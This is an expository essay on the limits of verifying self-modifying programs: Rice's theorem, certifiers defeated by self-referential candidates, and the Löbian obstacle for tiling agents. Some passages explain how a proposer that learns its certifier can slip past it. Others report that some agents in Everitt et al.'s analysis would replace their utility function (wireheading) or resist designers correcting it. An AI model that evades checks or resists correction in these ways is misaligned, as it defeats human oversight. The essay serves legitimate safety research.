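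In the paper's main theorem, Zhang and colleagues argue that a program like ω can reach any program text through a finite chain of rewrites, and that every program along the way can still rewrite itself. Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible strings from shortest to longest, storing each as inactive data. When the modifier reaches the desired text, a final rewrite installs it.

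This covers every text, including programs that loop forever and faulty doubling programs. The proof also uses an M and V chosen to suit the target. A particular program with its own M and V has only one successor at each stage, and if its M always returns the text unchanged, it will never change. The argument therefore shows what is possible with suitable modifiers, but not what a given program will become.

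Zhang and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a safety rule stored in the program's text has no absolute protection, because each part of the text can be changed by some possible rewrite. The same applies to an evaluator that is supposed to enforce the rule. A rule that must hold unconditionally needs something outside the program to enforce it.

Another theorem goes in the opposite direction. If a finite program can work out and carry out any edit to its own text without being given that text, it must contain a description of its working part and machinery for expanding that description. This follows from the same argument about length that leads to quines. The theorem shows that unrestricted self-editing requires von Neumann's two-part structure, but not that a program with this structure will choose good edits. The paper also proves that improvement is undecidable in general. It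 further proves that a version of ω with a proof checker as its evaluator and a proof searcher as its modifier matches the Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite worthwhile.

The "introspection threshold" is a conjecture. Its formal version states that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with the architecture of ω. An informal version also proposes a critical level of self-modelling, below which attempts at improvement stall or make things worse and above which every round brings real gains. The theorems don't establish that level, and the paper acknowledges that its architecture doesn't guarantee rising performance. It gives no scale for measuring self-modelling, so its threshold is as hard to locate as von Neumann's. Its review of experiments on language models finds partial self-knowledge, such as some ability to predict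 which answers will be right, but no evidence that current models meet the formal definition.

Evolution is hard to reconcile with any claim that improvement requires self-simulation, since organisms became more complicated without simulating themselves. Zhang and colleagues exclude it by considering only systems that compute their own edits. They also misread von Neumann when they describe random mutation as his "degenerative" regime. He used random mutation to explain how a machine that can already reproduce might pass on a change. If there is an introspection threshold, it applies only to systems that choose their own rewrites.

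### The evaluator that always halts

The construction depends most on V. The recursion theorem requires V to halt on every record it receives, but not to give correct verdicts. If V tests a doubling program only on 0 and 2, it always halts, but it accepts x × x. A program with this evaluator still fits the definition of ω, and it can replace a correct doubling routine with a faulty one while V reports no loss.

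A better evaluator could check more inputs, but it would still cover only T steps. If T is 1,000, a successor that works properly for 1,000 steps and then erases its own description leaves the same record as one that keeps working. Raising T to a million would still miss any fault that appears after the millionth step. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they avoid the undecidability of improvement by judging only this bounded behaviour. That makes V possible to build, but it leaves open whether success over T steps is a good reason to expect success afterwards.

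The assumption must hold again whenever the program replaces its evaluator. Zhang and colleagues prove that successors keep the ability to rewrite themselves under certain edits, provided that any new V and M also always halt. No procedure can check this for every possible replacement. The program could impose a time limit on the new evaluator, but it would need a default verdict for when the time runs out. Accepting by default would let through rewrites that haven't been fully checked, while rejecting by default would lose good rewrites that take too long to assess.

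## Why no procedure can judge every rewrite correctly

We can check a copy by comparing its text with the original, but a rewrite is supposed to differ. To judge a rewrite, we have to know what the new program will do on every input, however long it runs. Zhang and colleagues ensured that their evaluator halts by having it check only the first T steps. Rice's theorem rules out an evaluator that always halts and is also right about everything that happens after step T.

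### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved what is now called Rice's theorem in the early 1950s. It concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as doubling every input or returning a value on every input.

> Suppose some programs compute a function with a certain property and others do not. Then no procedure that always halts can decide correctly, for every program e, whether φ_e has the property.

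The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text. A procedure can easily check whether a program has fewer than 100 symbols or contains a multiplication sign.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI systems and give the standard proof. The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program M ever finishes on a given input w. Turing proved that no procedure can decide this correctly in every case. Given any procedure that is supposed to, we can write a program that obtains its own text, runs the procedure on that text, and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

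Suppose a procedure D always halts and correctly decides whether a program doubles every input. To find out whether M halts on w, we write a new program that takes an input x, runs M on w, ignores the result, and returns x + x. If M halts on w, the new program doubles every input. If M runs forever on w, the new program never returns anything. Running D on the new program would therefore solve the halting problem, so D cannot exist. The same argument works for any property that a program lacks if it never returns anything. If a program that never returns anything has the property, we replace x + x with a program that lacks it.

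An agent judging its own rewrites faces the same difficulty, because Rice's theorem covers the property of computing the same function as the agent's current program. So no procedure can always determine whether an edit meant only to speed up the program has changed its answers. The theorem rules out only a procedure that is right about every program, and many particular cases are easy, such as replacing x + x with 2 × x.

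### The candidate that defeats its certifier

Moser and colleagues use two functions to describe how rewrites are judged. The score J(p) measures how good a program p really is. The certifier V(p, q) always halts, returning 1 to accept q as a replacement for p or 0 to reject it. A certifier is sound if it accepts only real improvements, meaning that J(q) > J(p) whenever V(p, q) = 1. It is complete if it accepts every real improvement.

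They prove that no certifier is both sound and complete, even for a very simple score. Let J(p) be 1 if p returns 1 on input 0, and let it be 0 if p returns anything else or runs forever. The proof takes an arbitrary certifier V and constructs a candidate that V misjudges:

1. Let p be a program that returns 0 on every input, so J(p) = 0.
2. Let q be a program that obtains its own text, computes V(p, q), and returns 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that q exists. Since V always halts, so does q.
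3. If V accepts q, then q returns 0 and J(q) = 0. V has accepted a program that is no better than p, so V is not sound.
4. If V rejects q, then q returns 1 and J(q) = 1. V has rejected a real improvement, so V is not complete.

The candidate q runs the certifier V on itself, then returns 1, which makes it good, if V rejects it, and 0, which makes it bad, if V accepts it. For example, one certifier might accept every program shorter than 10,000 characters. Its q consists of this short test and a few extra lines, so the certifier accepts q, and q returns 0. Another certifier might run the candidate on input 0 for 1,000 steps and accept it if it returns 1 in that time. Its q starts by running this test on itself, which takes more than 1,000 steps. The test therefore ends before q returns anything, so the certifier rejects q, and q then returns 1. Rejecting every program that contains a copy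 of the certifier doesn't help, because q then returns 1 and the certifier has missed an improvement.

The proof works for any score that depends only on the function a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. The score could be a success rate on a set of tasks or an average reward. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof also shows how to build the misjudged candidate from the certifier's code, which matters if the system that proposes rewrites can learn to predict the certifier.

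Such candidates may be rare among programs not designed to defeat a certifier. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) tested 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, and about 1.6% of them performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, a test that watched only the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Watching 128 steps caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. But random programs are a poor guide to rewrites by a system that has learned what its certifier accepts.

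A program can be hard to judge even if it doesn't refer to a certifier, like the program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Pérez-Acle's version performs the forbidden operation if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It passed a test of a million steps, but it is safe only if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which had been neither proved nor disproved as of November 2026.

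### Searching, tossing coins and keeping secrets

An agent doesn't need to classify every possible rewrite, since one good rewrite is enough to make progress. Moser and colleagues therefore also consider a searcher, which receives the current program p and the code of a program that generates a list of proposals. The searcher must halt and either return one proposal from the list or report that it found no improvement. It is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement, and weakly complete if it returns a proposal whenever the list contains an improvement.

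No searcher is both sound and weakly complete for every list. Let p return 0 as before, and take a list that starts with a program q, followed by endless copies of p. The program q runs the searcher on this same list, then returns 0 if the searcher picked q and 1 if it did not. If the searcher picks q, then q returns 0 and is no better than p. Otherwise q returns 1 and is the only improvement on the list, but the searcher has either returned p or wrongly reported that it found nothing. Kleene's theorem lets q use the code of the list that contains it.

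A certifier that always halts cannot keep its probability of error to 1/3 or less on every pair of programs by tossing coins, even though q cannot predict how the coins will land. Suppose one could. For any given pair, only finitely many sequences of tosses could occur, so an ordinary program could go through them all and calculate the probability that the certifier accepts. For example, if the certifier tosses three coins and accepts after six of the eight possible sequences, that probability is 3/4. If the ordinary program accepted whenever the probability was at least 1/2, it would be a certifier that is never wrong, which the first theorem excludes.

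Keeping the certifier's code secret makes q harder to find, but q still exists, and a proposer can learn about the certifier from its past verdicts. Remembering earlier cases doesn't solve the problem either, since for every state of its memory the certifier misjudges some candidate. The theorems do not apply to a certifier that consults a person, because it is no longer just a program that always halts. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on judgements from outside the automated loop, but the person may still judge wrongly.

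The main theorems have been formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The formalisation covers the theorems about certifiers and searchers, and a positive result about searches with limited time.

### Accepting only rewrites that come with a proof

A certifier can easily be sound by rejecting every rewrite, or complete by accepting every rewrite. A more useful sound certifier accepts a rewrite only if it comes with a proof, in some fixed sound theory, that J(q) > J(p). Checking a given proof always finishes. The Gödel machine also requires a proof before it accepts a rewrite, but it searches for the proofs itself.

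Moser and colleagues point out that such a certifier misses infinitely many real improvements. To see why, suppose that it missed none. By going through all possible proofs, a program could then list every pair (p, q) in which q is better than p. This would solve the halting problem:

1. Given a program M and an input w, let p be the program that runs M on w and then returns 1. Let q be a program that simply returns 1.
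2. Run M on w and, at the same time, search the list for the pair (p, q).
3. If M halts, we will see it halt. If M never halts, p never returns 1, so q is better than p and the pair will appear on the list.

One of these must happen eventually, so we would always get an answer, which is impossible. The certifier therefore misses at least one improvement. In fact, it misses infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, we could add those to the list by hand and solve the halting problem.

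With this simple score, the gap does not affect an agent that has seen its own program return 0. A theory such as PA can check any finite run, so it misses a better successor only when the old program runs forever on input 0. If the agent's successor returns 1, the record of that run proves that the successor is better.

The gap is harder to avoid when the standard is safety. Consider a program r that searches for a proof, in the agent's theory, that r itself is safe. If r finds one, it performs the forbidden action. A proof that r is safe would make r unsafe, so a sound theory contains no such proof. The search therefore never ends, and r is safe. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound system of checkable evidence fails to certify a safe program of this kind, and that the program is only slightly longer than the procedure that checks the evidence. For four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters,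 Pérez-Acle built these uncertified programs by adding fewer than 950 characters to each certifier.

We have just shown that r is safe, but we cannot repeat the argument within the theory. The argument assumes that the theory proves nothing false, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the theory does not prove even its own consistency.

If a program is unsafe, a long enough run will eventually show the forbidden action. For other requirements, running the program may never show whether it complies. Suppose it must eventually answer every request. Answering one request doesn't guarantee that it will answer the next, and a request that has gone unanswered for a year may still get an answer tomorrow. Pérez-Acle therefore recommends requirements that a program can meet by a visible action, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts.

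### Staying with programs the agent understands

All these results concern procedures that must handle every possible program. An agent that writes its own rewrites can limit itself to programs that it knows how to judge. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems out of components and operations that already have proofs of the desired property. For example, if two programs always halt, running one after the other will always halt too, so we can chain any number of such programs without analysing the result from scratch. An ordinary neural network is a chain of layers that each do a fixed amount of computation, so it always halts.

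A network that always halts may still give bad answers. If its inputs have L bits, we could test all 2^L of them, but for L = 100 that means more than 10³⁰ tests. To avoid so many tests, Melo and colleagues suggest running a judging function on every output and replacing any output it rejects with a default that it accepts. This guarantees only that the judging function will accept every final output, so the designer must find a function that captures what people want.

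Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a guarantee for one fixed system may no longer hold after the system's next modification. The paper applies Rice's theorem to a rewriting rule and a property that the rule destroys in at least one program. Under some further conditions, no procedure can recognise all the programs that either have the property both before and after the rewrite or lack it both times. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

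The paper's own example shows that this conclusion is too strong. The property in the example is returning a value on every input. The rule keeps a program's answer on input 0 and makes the program run forever on all other inputs, so no program has the property after the rewrite. The only undecidable question is whether the program had it before. Other rules preserve the property just as predictably. A rule that adds 1 to every answer changes the function each time, but a program that always returned a number will still do so after any number of these rewrites.

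An agent that accepts only familiar kinds of program has to reject good programs of other kinds. The Linux operating system has the same drawback in eBPF, which runs small extension programs inside its core. A verifier admits only the extensions it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones too. Pérez-Acle measured this loss for tiny machines whose behaviour we can work out completely. The simplest rule was to admit only machines that do not contain the forbidden operation. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

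*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for neural networks. Its method calculates how far a network's parameters can move without crossing a safety boundary, and accepts only changes smaller than that. On the language model GPT-2, it accepted 35.2% of the safe changes. It is guaranteed to accept no unsafe ones if its estimate of the network's sensitivity to changes is correct.

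### Limiting time and proposals

Another option is to judge only what a program does within a limited time. Moser and colleagues define a bounded score J_T, which counts an answer only if the program produces it within T steps. They describe a searcher that considers at most B proposals and skips any that take too long to generate. It runs the current program and each proposal for up to T steps and returns the first proposal with a higher bounded score than the current program. The searcher always halts, and any proposal it returns raises the bounded score. If all B proposals are generated in time and at least one raises the bounded score, the searcher will return one that does. The limits can differ from case to case, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

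The self-referential candidate no longer works. To compute the searcher's decision, it has to run the searcher, which simulates the candidate for T steps. This takes more than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time before returning anything and its bounded score is 0.

Checking every proposal for the full T steps is slow, and Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be much faster and still always be right. For any checker that decides whether programs perform a forbidden action within T steps, there is a short program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough, the program still has time to make the prediction false. A checker that is always right therefore needs roughly as long as it would take to run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the forbidden action does no harm. Pérez-Acle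 tried eight checkers against programs of this kind, and only the one that simulated the program for all T steps was right.

### Five approved rewrites that make a program worse

Even if a certifier judges the bounded score perfectly, the true score can fall with every rewrite. Moser and colleagues show this with a chain of programs, illustrated here with ten tasks numbered 0 to 9. The right answer to every task is 1. The true score counts all right answers, while the bounded score counts only those that arrive within T steps.

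The first program, p₀, solves all ten tasks but waits T + 1 steps before each answer, so its true score is 10 and its bounded score is 0. Each rewrite then answers one more task immediately but gets one more wrong. The program p₁ answers task 0 immediately but gets task 9 wrong, p₂ also answers task 1 immediately but also gets task 8 wrong, and so on.

| Program | Fast right answers | Slow right answers | Wrong answers | Bounded score | True score |
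|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| p₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| p₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| p₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| p₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| p₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A certifier that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all five rewrites, which raise that score from 0 to 5 but lower the true score from 10 to 5. None of these programs refers to itself or to the certifier, so this can happen without anyone trying to defeat it. Systems that accept rewrites because of their benchmark scores run the same risk.

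If answers that take more than T steps are useless, p₅ is the best of the six programs, but if slow answers matter, the certifier has approved a loss every time. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting the programs with a larger time limit. A limit long enough for the slow answers would give p₀ all ten points and reveal the losses. However, the construction works for every T, so another chain of rewrites could cause losses that the larger limit also misses. It is still an open question how fast the true score can fall when the rewrites adapt to the schedule of these tests.

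### Whose measure counts as better

The true score in this example stays the same while the program changes. But an agent that can rewrite its whole program can also rewrite its measure of success. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, ask when an agent would choose to do this. Their agents have a utility function, which gives each situation a value between 0 and 1. Each agent tries to maximize its total utility, with later utility counting for less.

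One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets its utility from legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface allows the agent to enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. What the agent does about the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time. Entering the command is therefore an optimal choice. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the agent expects a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10, the highest possible total, even if it loses every game from then on.
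- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but predicts its own actions as if its program would never change. Changing its utility function makes no difference to its calculation, so it might do so by accident.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it takes into account how the changed program would act. It predicts that it would stop trying to win at chess, so it does not enter the command.

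Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing the best actions by its original utility function will keep doing so after any rewrites it makes. Hibbard reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a definite gain. The later proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

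A realistic agent, which judges successors by its present utility function, will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in that function. If it is supposed to learn its utility function gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. The proof also assumes that the agent can work out the expected utility of every rewrite. By Rice's theorem, no program can do this for all rewrites, so in practice an agent needs a more limited reason to trust its successor, such as a proof about that particular successor.

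## Why a proof-based agent cannot approve a successor as strong as itself

Rice's theorem limits procedures that must judge every program, so an agent may be able to avoid this limit by proving something about one particular successor. But proofs also have a limit, which applies even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wanted an agent design that approves successors of the same design, which approve further successors of that design, and so on without end. They called this property tiling, because the design repeats like floor tiles. The most straightforward design fails to tile because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

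Moser and colleagues mention this difficulty alongside their own results about certifiers, but it has a different cause. Their proofs use a candidate built to defeat the certifier, whereas Löb's theorem causes trouble for an agent even when its successor is cooperative, well designed and written in code that the agent fully understands.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent theory at least as strong as PA, and let □φ mean that T proves φ. Löb's theorem is:

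> If T proves "if □φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

Conversely, if T proves φ, it also proves "if □φ, then φ", because an implication holds whenever its conclusion does. So T proves exactly those instances of the soundness schema whose φ it can already prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this in terms of trust: a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it already knows the answer.

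Take Goldbach's conjecture as φ. If PA could prove the statement "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", it could also prove the conjecture, even though the statement leaves open whether a proof exists. The same holds for every other instance of the schema, including the one for the conjecture's negation. A theory that could prove the whole schema about its own proofs could therefore prove every sentence in its language and its negation, which would make it inconsistent.

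The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". We can build L in the same way as a quine. We start with the template "if T proves the result of filling the gap in x with x's own text, then φ", where x is a gap to be filled with a text. Putting the template's own text into this gap gives L. L therefore refers to the provability of the template filled with its own text, which is L itself. The Python quine does the same with `s % s`, and Kleene's proof does it with S(q, q). In arithmetic, code numbers take the place of texts. Filling a gap is a mechanical operation that T can follow, so T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ, where the arrow means "if … then".

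The rest of the proof needs only the three links between proof and provability from the first section. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | L is equivalent to □L → φ |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | T proves line 1, so it proves that line 1 is provable |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | if an implication and its condition are provable, so is its conclusion |
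| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | the same rule again |
| 5 | □L → □□L | if L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable |
| 6 | □L → □φ | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 8 | □L → φ | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | line 8 is equivalent to L |
| 10 | □L | T proves line 9 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

Only line 7 uses the assumption. The first six lines hold for every φ, including false ones, so T can always prove that if L is provable, so is φ. With line 7, T can infer φ from the existence of a proof of φ, which is enough to prove L and then φ.

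Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we let φ be 0 = 1. The statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement, it also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

ZFC comes close to proving its own consistency. Any proof uses only finitely many axioms, and ZFC can prove that any particular finite set of its axioms is consistent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* points out that ZFC can even prove that, for every finite set of its axioms, there is a ZFC proof that the set is consistent. If ZFC could conclude that whatever it proves is true, it would follow that every finite set of its axioms is consistent, and hence that ZFC is consistent. But going from "provable in ZFC" to "true" requires the soundness schema for ZFC.

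We can't solve the problem by adding the schema as an axiom either. The recursion theorem lets us write a theory whose axioms include PA and the soundness schema for the theory itself, but by Löb's theorem, such a theory proves every statement. If we instead add the schema for PA to PA, we get a stronger theory that proves PA sound but does not prove its own soundness. Löb's theorem limits what PA can prove about its own proofs, but this is not evidence that PA is unsound.

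### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's basic agent has a theory T, a goal and a set of possible actions. It takes an action only after proving in T that the action leads either to the goal or to a harmless default, roughly what would happen if the agent did nothing.

In one example, the agent can set two registers, each holding a number. It earns $20 if the numbers have sum 8 and product 12, but loses $1,000 if it sets them wrong. We can assume that it leaves the registers alone by default. T proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, so the agent can set the registers to 2 and 6. It can't set them to 3 and 5, whose product is 15. The agent needs a proof because the penalty is so large that an agent that guessed would have to be right more than 98% of the time to avoid losing money on average.

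The agent could also build a successor and let it set the registers. Building a successor is an action like any other, so the parent must first prove that doing so leads to the goal or to the default. This puzzle is small enough that the parent could run the successor's program, see that it chooses 2 and 6, and check those numbers. But then the parent would have solved the puzzle itself and would not need a successor.

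### Trusting a successor without predicting it

A successor is most useful when it can find actions that its parent could not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to trust a smarter successor without predicting its particular actions. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author cannot work out what a character much smarter than the author would do. MIRI's *New report*, which introduces a later paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, likewise explains that an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

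People can have good reason to trust a program even when they can't predict its actions. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have predicted its moves without playing as well as it did. They still had good reason to expect strong moves, because they knew how it searched for moves and what goal it was built to achieve.

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's setting, the parent has to reason about all of the successor's possible actions at once. It may prove, for example, that the successor will change the registers only if it has a proof that the new numbers are right, but it may not base its approval on predicting which numbers the successor will choose.

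They make this easier by dividing an agent into a suggester and a verifier. The suggester looks for a promising action and a proof that the action is acceptable. The verifier allows the action only if every step of the proof is correct. The suggester can use any method, including guesswork, and the parent does not have to understand or trust it. A bad suggester may waste time or find nothing, but it cannot get an invalid proof past a working verifier. The verifier can be much simpler than the suggester, because checking a proof is routine even when finding it took ingenuity.

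This division relies on valid proofs remaining valid whatever else we learn. A probability can rise or fall as new evidence comes in, so a suggester could make a bad action look good by presenting only the evidence in its favour, and a verifier that checked each piece separately would not detect the omission. In the discussion under the paper's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky gives this difference as the reason the division does not carry over directly to agents that weigh probabilities.

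### The step that fails

Suppose the successor has a much better suggester than the parent but the same verifier, which checks proofs in T. The parent would like to reason as follows, where a and b can be any two numbers:

1. The successor sets the registers to a and b only if its verifier has accepted a proof in T that a and b have sum 8 and product 12.
2. So if the successor sets the registers to a and b, T proves that a and b have sum 8 and product 12.
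3. If T proves that a and b have sum 8 and product 12, then they do.
4. So if the successor changes the registers at all, it chooses a correct setting. Otherwise, the result is the harmless default. It is therefore acceptable to build the successor.

The parent can establish step 1 by reading the verifier's code. Step 2 follows from step 1, and step 4 would follow from the first three. But step 3 is a case of the soundness schema for T, and the parent has to prove it in T. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 3 for a pair of numbers only if T also proves that the pair is correct. T can prove that 2 and 6 are a correct pair, but the parent needs step 3 for every pair the successor might choose.

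T proves that 3 × 5 = 15, so for the pair 3 and 5, step 3 amounts to the claim that T never proves 3 × 5 = 12. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including 3 × 5 = 12, so ruling out such a proof is the same as proving that T is consistent, which T cannot do. The parent therefore cannot rule out that the successor will find a proof of the wrong answer, even though the parent can multiply 3 by 5 itself.

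*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes the problem in terms of consistency. If each agent in a sequence has to prove that building the next one achieves the goal, it also has to prove that the next one's theory is consistent. Otherwise the next agent might be able to "prove" that any action achieves the goal. Consistency is enough in the register example, where simple arithmetic exposes a wrong setting, but not if the successor has to prove that something will eventually happen.

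Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The parent has no proof that the successor is acceptable, and its own rule forbids it to act without one, even though it has found nothing wrong with the successor.

The obstacle also applies to an exact copy. The agent can easily produce one by the methods that make quines possible, and it can prove that the copy has the same text. But the copy uses the same verifier and may act on any proof in T, just as the agent does, so the agent's argument for approving it still fails at step 3.

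When the agent finds its own proof that 2 and 6 are correct, it can act on that proof without proving that everything T proves is true, because its designers wrote its program to act on proofs. To approve the copy, however, it needs that general claim, since it is judging proofs that it has not seen. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, notes that such an agent cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the modification.

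An agent that had to show only that a successor is no worse than itself could approve a copy by proving that both programs give the same answers. It could approve a faster sorting routine in the same way. But this argument works only for successors that make the same decisions as the parent, so the agent could not use it to approve one that makes better decisions.

### Handing over to a weaker theory

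The parent can carry out step 3 if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let T0 be PA, let T1 be T0 plus the soundness schema for T0, let T2 be T1 plus the soundness schema for T1, and so on. An agent that uses T1 can prove that whatever T0 proves is true, so it can approve a successor that acts only on proofs in T0. Likewise, an agent that uses T2 can approve a successor that uses T1.

An agent that starts with T7 can therefore approve a successor with T6, which can approve one with T5, and so on down to T0, for a total of seven rewrites. The last agent can still act on its own proofs, but it cannot use this argument to approve another successor unless that successor uses a theory weaker than PA. Starting with T1000 would allow a thousand rewrites, but the number is still fixed in advance.

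An agent can put off fixing the maximum number of rewrites by starting at an infinite level. Let Tω be the theory that contains all the axioms of T0, T1, T2 and so on. An agent that uses Tω can approve a successor that uses any of these theories. If it chooses T1,000,000, a million more rewrites can follow. It could choose a higher level, but any level it chooses sets a finite limit on the number of later rewrites.

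Adding the soundness schema for Tω gives a higher level, Tω+1, and we can continue far beyond that. Mathematicians label all these levels, finite and infinite, with ordinals. Each approval moves to a smaller ordinal, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps. So no starting level allows an endless chain of approvals.

Each agent in the chain can also prove less mathematics than its parent. One example is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching creature that grows new ones in response. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that the player eventually wins with any mechanical strategy. PA can prove this for each particular starting hydra, but it cannot prove the general statement. T1 can, provided that its soundness schema also covers formulas about an unspecified number. It first proves that, for every hydra, PA can prove the player wins,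 and then uses the soundness of PA to conclude that the player beats them all. An agent that moves from T1 to T0 loses this conclusion. A successor might still be better in practice, because it might find proofs much faster, but it cannot prove some truths that its parent could.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes to avoid this problem by keeping the belief in soundness outside the logic. An agent that relies on a logic presumably believes it is sound, so the essay lets the agent hold this as a separate belief and apply it to proofs from any source. The agent could then accept the work of a more powerful subordinate that uses the same logic. A commenter replied that the logic and the belief together form a new system, and that an agent using it trusts the old logic but not the new system. This seems right if the agent uses the belief to decide what to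 do, because an agent that reasons in T0 and believes T0 is sound is in effect reasoning in T1. Such an agent can approve a successor that uses only T0, but not one that also has the extra belief.

### Supervising the successor or freezing the verifier

The parent could instead check the successor's proofs one at a time. If the successor sends a proof that 2 and 6 are correct, the parent can work through it and reach the same conclusion without the soundness schema. Weaver distinguishes between accepting a second agent's judgement about a particular action and giving it general permission to act, and regards the second as harder because the first agent must vouch for every judgement the other might make.

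Checking each of the successor's proofs works only while the parent stays in charge. The successor then acts as a new suggester for the old verifier, and every action must wait for the parent's approval, so the parent cannot shut itself down or send the successor beyond its supervision. The parent may also be unable to justify building the successor. If building it costs 5 dollars, the parent must show in advance that the expense will lead to something good, but it cannot prove in general that the actions it later approves will be right. Such an agent has the same difficulty when its plans depend on its own future decisions.

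A more promising option is to make the verifier permanent and let the agent rewrite only the suggester. Weaver mentions restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite as one possible solution. If the designers exempt the suggester from the proof requirement, the agent can change it freely. The designers have to establish that T is sound and that the verifier works, but they need to do this only once and can use a stronger theory. This seems to me a satisfactory answer for an agent that needs only better ways of finding proofs, provided the suggester cannot tamper with the verifier.

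That condition takes some care to meet. A commenter on the announcement proposed an AI that could change its beliefs but not its algorithms for thinking and deciding. The commenter pointed out that making arbitrary calculations is different from running arbitrary code, which might alter other calculations on the same machine, but conceded that restrictions that keep an AI from damaging itself might also keep it from becoming very smart.

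A permanent verifier also preserves its faults and limits the agent to what T can prove. A ban on changing certain lines of code does not stop the agent from building a second machine with a different verifier. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want an agent to treat itself as part of the world, so that rewriting its program and building another machine are both ordinary actions with consequences. If the ban does not cover the second machine, the agent needs another reason to approve it. If that machine acts on proofs in T, the obstacle returns.

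The parent could also avoid step 3 by choosing a successor it can check directly. In the register example, it could add a line of code that adds and multiplies the two numbers before the successor writes them. The parent could then prove that the successor never writes a wrong setting, because the proof would be about the arithmetic rather than the reliability of T. Engineers verify real programs in much the same way, by reasoning about what the code does.

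This is the best answer whenever a short test can recognise a good action. It helps less when the successor must design further successors for situations nobody has foreseen. The first agent's designers cannot examine the millionth successor, whose design may use principles they don't know. They would like to argue that it is safe because its parent approves only safe successors, and that its parent is safe for the same reason, all the way back to the first agent. To use the same argument about its own descendants, the first agent would have to rely on proofs it has not seen.

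### Whether an agent needs proofs at all

People change their habits, train their successors and hand over important work without proving any of it safe. But according to the announcement, a self-improving AI might go through far more changes than a person does. Yudkowsky considers a billion successive modifications. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, we would expect about a thousand catastrophes. Even if each chance were one in ten billion, the total risk would be about 10%. Testing a program on a sample of problems cannot easily establish such small probabilities.

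If the axioms are true and the verifier works, every theorem is true, so a billion theorems are no riskier than one. But if an axiom is false, many approvals may fail together. Yudkowsky therefore claims only that proofs avoid adding a separate risk at every rewrite, not that they give absolute safety. He restricts the argument to changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to how the agent represents its goals, and to the early stages of self-modification, which would happen inside a computer chip, where the environment is predictable.

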